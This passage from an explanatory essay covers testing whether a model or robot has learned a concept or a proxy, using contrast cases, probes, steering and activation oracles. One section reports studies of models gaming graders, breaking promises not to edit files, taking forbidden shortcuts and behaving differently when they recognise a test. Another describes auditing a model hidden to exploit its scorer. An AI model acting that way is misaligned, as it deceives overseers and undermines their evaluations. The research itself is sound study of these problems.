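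If the feature wrongly gives a good path a low score, it does less damage than if it gives a bad path a high score, because the planner usually has other good paths to choose from. Classification accuracy counts both errors equally, which helps explain why the perceptual concepts that Bobu and colleagues taught from labels did better at classifying scenes than at producing correct poses.

A tester can run the same search on purpose. In a simulator, the computer can search mug positions within 30 centimetres of the woman's face for the 20 that the feature rates as least intrusive, and she can check them. For fragility, it can search a large collection of photographs for the objects the robot is most certain are sturdy. If she uses the errors she finds for further teaching, she has to repeat the search, because retraining can move the errors elsewhere. The search should cover only positions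 the arm can reach and photographs a camera could take.

### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these tests need someone to decide what the right answer is. Part of fragility is factual, since a family could find out how much force cracks a plate by cracking one, but how carefully to handle a cheap plate compared with a grandmother's wine glass depends on what the family values. With personal space, only the person the robot approaches can decide what is right, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that people's rules differ.

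If a robot works in one home, the people who live there should label the test. If a woman and her husband want the robot to keep different distances from them, averaging their labels would produce a test that suits neither. The robot needs to recognise whom it is approaching, and the test should score it separately for each person. When they disagree about how to treat a shared object, erring on the side of care usually does less harm.

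A manufacturer has to satisfy people it has never met, who may disagree about how a concept applies. Linguists have a similar problem when they test language models on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, because native speakers often disagree about which is acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines 1,693 such pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers, and calls the share who chose the intended sentence the pair's *support*. A manufacturer could measure support for its contrast cases too. If nine of 12 people say that a mug is too close, no single answer can agree with more than 75% of them. The robot should get nearly all the unanimous cases right, and in the contested ones keep the larger distance or ask.

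Letting a language model decide which cases are valid takes less work, but as that paper's title states, it makes the test easier for language models. The model may discard the cases that models get wrong, which are the ones a tester most needs.

Language models are also unreliable at marking open-ended answers. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of whether a chatbot gives in to users who contradict it. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader reduced the number of flagged conversations from 93 to 40 out of 400, although the chatbot's answers were identical. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions moved safety scores by up to 24 percentage points. Simpler automatic marking can be worse. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that fixed scoring rules often marked correct answers as wrong, which made models seem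 more sensitive to a question's wording than they were. Contrast cases with a yes-or-no answer avoid most of these problems, because a person has labelled them in advance and marking only requires comparing the model's answer with the label.

People are inconsistent too, so if the woman labels a contrast case differently before and after the teaching, she can move it to the borderline group.

### What behaviour cannot settle

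Contrast cases can show that a system has not learned a concept, but they can't prove that it has. Gardner and colleagues describe this as "solely negative predictive power". Nobody can test every case, or write contrast cases for a proxy they haven't listed. If every ceramic object in the test happens to be light, the robot could get a perfect score and still bang a heavy ceramic casserole against the oven door.

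Random cases give some protection here, even though they are weak against any particular proxy. If the robot handles 300 randomly chosen objects without an error, its total error rate is probably below 1%, whatever the cause of the errors. This holds only for the same mix of objects, so the family would have to test again if the mix changed, for example after moving house or inheriting a porcelain collection.

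The other difficulty is that a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A robot arm with five features can't do this, but a robot that plans with a large language model might. Two systems can also give the same answers for different reasons. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report by 钛媒体, describes a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether models do what developers want or what they expect a grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers separated them by training two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Each copy then promised not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. For a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the copy that learned the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of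 the time, compared with 9% for the copy that learned it rewards honesty.

A model can fail a test because it has misunderstood what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved their results substantially in opposite directions.

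*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment, in a single environment, that added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the line added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

The family can reduce this problem by mixing contrast cases into ordinary work and comparing the results with those of an announced test. For instance, they could leave a ceramic plate among the steel bowls on a normal evening. They can't count on the model to say when it has noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

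## Looking inside the model for the concept

A robot that passes every contrast case may still be relying on a proxy that nobody thought to test. Examining its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while it works, can narrow down the possibilities. The weakest useful evidence is a feature in the activations from which someone can read the concept. The evidence is stronger if the robot also uses that feature when it acts, and stronger still if the feature tracks fragility in objects that are fragile but not glass, or glass but not fragile. These tests require access to the network, so usually only the manufacturer or someone with an open model can run them.

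### Reading the concept out with a probe

To build a *probe* that reads fragility from the activations, a tester would:

1. Show the robot labelled objects and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Fit weights w and b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for fragile objects and close to 0 for sturdy ones, without changing the robot's network.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on objects it has not seen.

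A high probe score shows that the activations contain information correlated with the label. But the probe is also trained, so it may have learned much of the distinction itself. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can divide almost any 100 objects into any two groups, even random ones, because it has more weights than there are objects. Its accuracy on its training examples is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the concept.

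Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They were testing whether an early language model, ELMo, represents parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

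| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task, but far better at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change the conclusion about where a model represents something. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

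*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be unlike real language, because it requires "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. Low selectivity is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, but it doesn't measure how well the model represents the concept.

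A control task can also test whether a probe relies on a suspected proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.26 to 0.28 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

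The same design works for glass. If a tester shuffles the labels within each material in the kitchen of 100 objects, a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can score about 97% by detecting glass. A perfect fragility probe would beat that by only about three points. With equal numbers of fragile glass, sturdy glass, fragile non-glass and sturdy non-glass objects, the control's score falls to about 50%, so a perfect probe would beat it by about 50 points.

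### Concept activation vectors

A probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network responds to what it reads. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues took a step in that direction with *concept activation vectors*. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations for examples of the concept from those for random examples. The concept activation vector v points from the random side to the concept side, at right angles to the boundary.
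2. For each input x, calculate how the score g for some answer would change if the activations moved slightly along v. This is the derivative S(x) = ∇g(h)·v.
3. Report the share of inputs for which S is positive.

If moving towards "fragile" raises the robot's score for "grip gently" on 80 of 100 wine glasses, the result is 0.8. Since any direction gives some result, the researchers repeat the procedure with different random examples. They also build vectors that separate one random set from another. If the concept's results do not differ significantly from those of the random vectors, they reject the concept.

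Passing this test shows that the output is sensitive to the direction, but not that the direction means "fragile". A vector for glass would pass just as easily, because random vectors represent neither fragility nor glass. The score also counts tiny and large effects equally, because it uses only the sign of S.

The vector also depends on the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many halves the typical deviation. More examples do not solve the problems Nicolson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explaining Explainability*, where vectors for the same concept were inconsistent between layers and vectors for different concepts were entangled. To check for entanglement, a tester should also build a vector for "glass".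 If it points in nearly the same direction as the one for "fragile", the method can't separate the two concepts.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

To find out whether the robot uses a feature, a tester can change it and see what the robot does. Let u be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. There are three common changes:

- **Add:** replace h with h + αu, where α is the strength of the push.
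- **Remove:** replace h with h − (h·u)u, as in concept ablation fine-tuning, but while the finished robot is working.
- **Swap:** give object A the feature value of object B by replacing h_A with h_A + ((h_B − h_A)·u)u.

The swap leaves everything else about A unchanged. Suppose a ceramic plate has activations (0.9, 3), a steel plate has (0.1, 5), and u = (1, 0). After the swap, the ceramic plate has (0.1, 3). Copying all the activations would give it (0.1, 5), and the tester could not tell which number had changed the grip.

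If changing the feature changes the robot's grip, the feature can affect behaviour. If the grip stays the same, the robot may not use the feature, or another feature may supply the same information. A large change to the feature can also alter behaviour by damaging the network. A tester should try a change of the same size in a random direction, check that unrelated behaviour stays the same, and keep the feature within the range that real objects produce.

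A direction that works well for reading a concept from a model's activations can work poorly for changing that concept. Suppose one activation equals fragility plus brightness, and another equals brightness alone. The best probe for fragility subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when only fragility rises by 1, the activations change by (1, 0). Pushing the activations along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which represents brightness. Subtracting the average activations for sturdy objects from those for fragile ones gives the right direction here, if both groups have the same average brightness.

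### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

All these methods start with a concept that someone already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits activations into a long list of candidate features without using labels. Its encoder turns the activations h into feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature:

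‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(number of features that are not zero)

Each input should therefore activate only a few features, which people or language models name by looking at what activates them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which roughly ten were active at a time. To test a feature, they fixed its value, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error h − ĥ to keep what the autoencoder had missed. They caution that the features may not be a complete list, so the absence of a "fragile" feature does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

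*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. The methods trained on labelled examples had 144 per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. The detection scores below give the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the same three ratings used in the tests of new words.

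| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without using the model | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its automatic name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

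Probes detected concepts almost as well as any other method but were worse than most at steering the model, so detecting a concept inside a model is weak evidence about what controls its behaviour. Word counts alone scored 0.914 on the detection test, which suggests that much of the test depended on vocabulary. Similarly, a probe on a robot's activations might do no better than a probe on the raw camera image, so a tester should run both.

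Labelled examples greatly improved detection with autoencoder features but did not improve steering. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, whichever method supplied the direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the verdict on autoencoders. They matched features to tags that people had given posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to influence the output. For several forums, these features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 on average in *AxBench*. Instructions in the prompt still worked better.

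This shows that some autoencoder features have accurate names and strong effects. It is less encouraging for someone who needs one particular concept, such as a family that needs "fragile" and can't switch to "baseball" just because baseball has a better feature. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that had no good match. The tags were also simpler concepts, and prompting did better with them too.

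### Comparing a model before and after teaching

Teaching changes only some of what a model does, so a tester can look at the change alone. One method is to run the same inputs through the model before and after teaching, average the activations in each case and subtract:

δ = average activation after − average activation before

A language model's output layer can show which words δ makes more likely. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tried this on copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and had to avoid saying it. The secret word ranked high in δ when a copy was giving hints, but sometimes ranked little better than chance when copies refused to answer or discussed something else. The inputs should therefore call for the concept, so for fragility they should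 involve kitchenware rather than sofas.

Their linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even on unrelated topics. But the probes' training and test data came from the same trained copies, so the probes may have detected which copy the data came from rather than the concept. Comparing one robot before and after teaching has a similar weakness, because δ includes everything that changed. If all the teaching photographs came from one kitchen, part of δ may reflect that kitchen. Training a second copy on the same photographs with shuffled labels would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs.

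Another method trains a model to describe changes in its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which referred to a hidden topic only when given a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model answer "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 versions, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. A stronger model guessing the topic from each version's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When the questions included the secret code, the stronger model did about as well as the adapter, so the adapter's advantage was that it did not need the code.

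The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. Nobody has tested whether such an adapter could distinguish a model that learned "fragile" from one that learned "glass". Training it to do so would probably require thousands of models that had learned various concepts and proxies. A manufacturer might be able to produce that many, but a household could not.

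### Models that describe activations in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model under study and add the recorded activations to the copy's own at placeholder words in a question. They train the copy on about a million examples whose answers they know from the original text. A tester can then record a robot's activations as it looks at a plate and ask the oracle, "Does this object need careful handling?"

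The results depend heavily on the task. When models were hiding a secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Oracles for three open models recalled about 14% of the facts the models had learned about invented people, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models' own knowledge was brittle, since they could answer open-ended questions about the facts but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

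Oracles can also interpret the difference between a model before and after training. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models that had learned to give risky or harmful advice about money, sport or health. The oracle scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with it. An oracle at that level could show that a robot had learned something about kitchenware, but not that it had learned the wrong thing.

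Researchers have documented several kinds of error:

- **Vague answers.** According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), one evaluation found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.
- **Invented details.** *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles confidently make things up when pressed to be specific.
- **Answers from nearby text.** The same paper found that many apparent successes came from reconstructing the text around an activation. An oracle that recognises a wine glass could similarly answer "fragile" from general knowledge, whatever the robot had learned. A steel tin that holds glass ornaments would be a better test.
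- **A preference for "no".** On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with a score of 0.83 where 0.5 is guessing. A tester should therefore compare how strongly an oracle leans towards "yes" for a ceramic plate and for a steel one.

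Asking the oracle repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement can't correct an error the oracle makes every time.

A tester should train the oracle before the robot learns "fragile", and not update it on the taught robot. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on a copy of a model with a secret word to become especially good at finding that word. But when the copies had trained only on the game and could give hints, this oracle named the word in 35% of cases, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. An oracle trained on a copy with a different secret reached 71%. Probes could still find the secret word inside the oracle that failed to name it.

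*Natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activations in words without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activations from it. Neither training step checks whether the description is true. One model they audited had the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scores its answers. The descriptions helped an automated investigator find this aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for what the habits had in common. A sparse autoencoder could likewise have features for "glass" and "porcelain" but none for "fragile".

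The descriptions contain many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 was accurate in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. The post also reports an experiment in which a small version started training from deliberately false descriptions. Its reconstructions explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more reliable.

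A tester can check a description by changing it. Like Hewitt and colleagues' plug-in evaluation, this tests whether the description affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers carried a "penalty" instead of a "reward", and added the resulting change in activations to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change in activations. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the method is not dependable. In another test, an edit intended to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time.

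### Can a probe find a proxy that it shares?

A probe trained on the family's original 100 objects may learn to detect glass instead of fragility, just as the robot may. If both learned glass, they would agree, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the robot had learned fragility. The probe might also miss real fragility in a robot that had learned it. Concept activation vectors, differences between averages and autoencoder features chosen with labels have the same problem, because they depend on the same examples.

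But the probe can be trained on different examples. The probes in *AxBench* needed only 144 examples each, so a tester could use 36 objects from each of the four combinations of fragile or sturdy and glass or not. A probe that detected glass instead of fragility would then score 50%. As with contrast cases, the probe should be tested on different kinds of object from those it was trained on. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept score is already a readout, but leakage can add other information to it, so it needs the same test.

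Balancing the probe's examples has two limits. First, the probe may itself combine thinness and brittleness into "fragile", even if the robot never does. Running the same probe on the robot before the teaching shows whether the information was already there, and changing the feature shows whether the robot uses it. Second, as with counterexamples, testers can't balance a proxy they don't suspect. Methods that need no labels can suggest candidates. If the change after teaching points towards "transparent" or "kitchen cabinet", the tester knows what to balance next, even if the suggestion later proves wrong.

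### An audit of a taught "fragile" feature

Suppose the family's robot had trouble with ceramic plates, and the family added some to its lessons. The robot now handles them gently. It may have learned fragility, or it may have kept its glass detector and added a separate feature for ceramic. A tester can examine the feature that the robot appears to use for "fragile", working in a simulator so that nothing breaks:

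1. **Read it out.** Find the feature's direction with a linear probe, and scale its value so that it is 1 for a wine glass and 0 for a steel plate.
2. **Test the readout on contrast cases.** Check its value for a ceramic plate and for a toughened-glass pan.
3. **Remove it.** Set the feature to 0 while the robot grips a wine glass, and then while it grips a ceramic plate.
4. **Swap it.** Exchange the feature's values between a ceramic plate and a steel plate of the same size and weight, and leave all other activations alone.

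Suppose the robot normally grips with a force of 10, and a feature that calls for care lowers the force by 5. The tests would then give these results for three different robots:

| Test | Learned "fragile" | Learned "glass" | Learned "glass" and "ceramic" separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal force on the ceramic plate | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Readout for the ceramic plate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout for the toughened-glass pan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
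| Force on the wine glass after removal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Force on the ceramic plate after removal | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Forces on the ceramic and steel plates after the swap | 10 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 10 |

Removing the feature for the wine glass shows that all three robots use it, but not whether it represents fragility. The robot with only a glass detector already fails the behavioural test because it grips the ceramic plate too hard. The robot with two separate features passes that test, but swapping the feature's values between the ceramic plate and the steel plate shows that the feature doesn't represent fragility. If it did, the swap would make the robot grip the ceramic plate hard and the steel plate gently. Because the feature detects glass, its value is 0 for both plates, and the swap doesn't change the robot's grip.

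The tester needs to repeat the swap with a wine glass and a steel goblet, because the grip on the plates would also stay the same if the robot ignored the feature. If the forces switch for that pair but not for the two plates, the feature detects glass. If the forces don't change for either pair, the probe may have found the wrong direction, and the tester should refit it on balanced examples.

Real results will be less tidy. A swap might move the force from 5 to 7, which would suggest that other features also affect the grip. The tester should use many pairs and compare each swap with a change of the same size in a random direction. A robot might also store fragility in more than one place, so that it still grips the ceramic plate gently after one copy is removed. To help determine whether there is a second copy, the tester can try an egg, which is neither glass nor ceramic. A robot with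 a second copy of "fragile" should still grip the egg gently, while one that has learned only the two materials would crush it.
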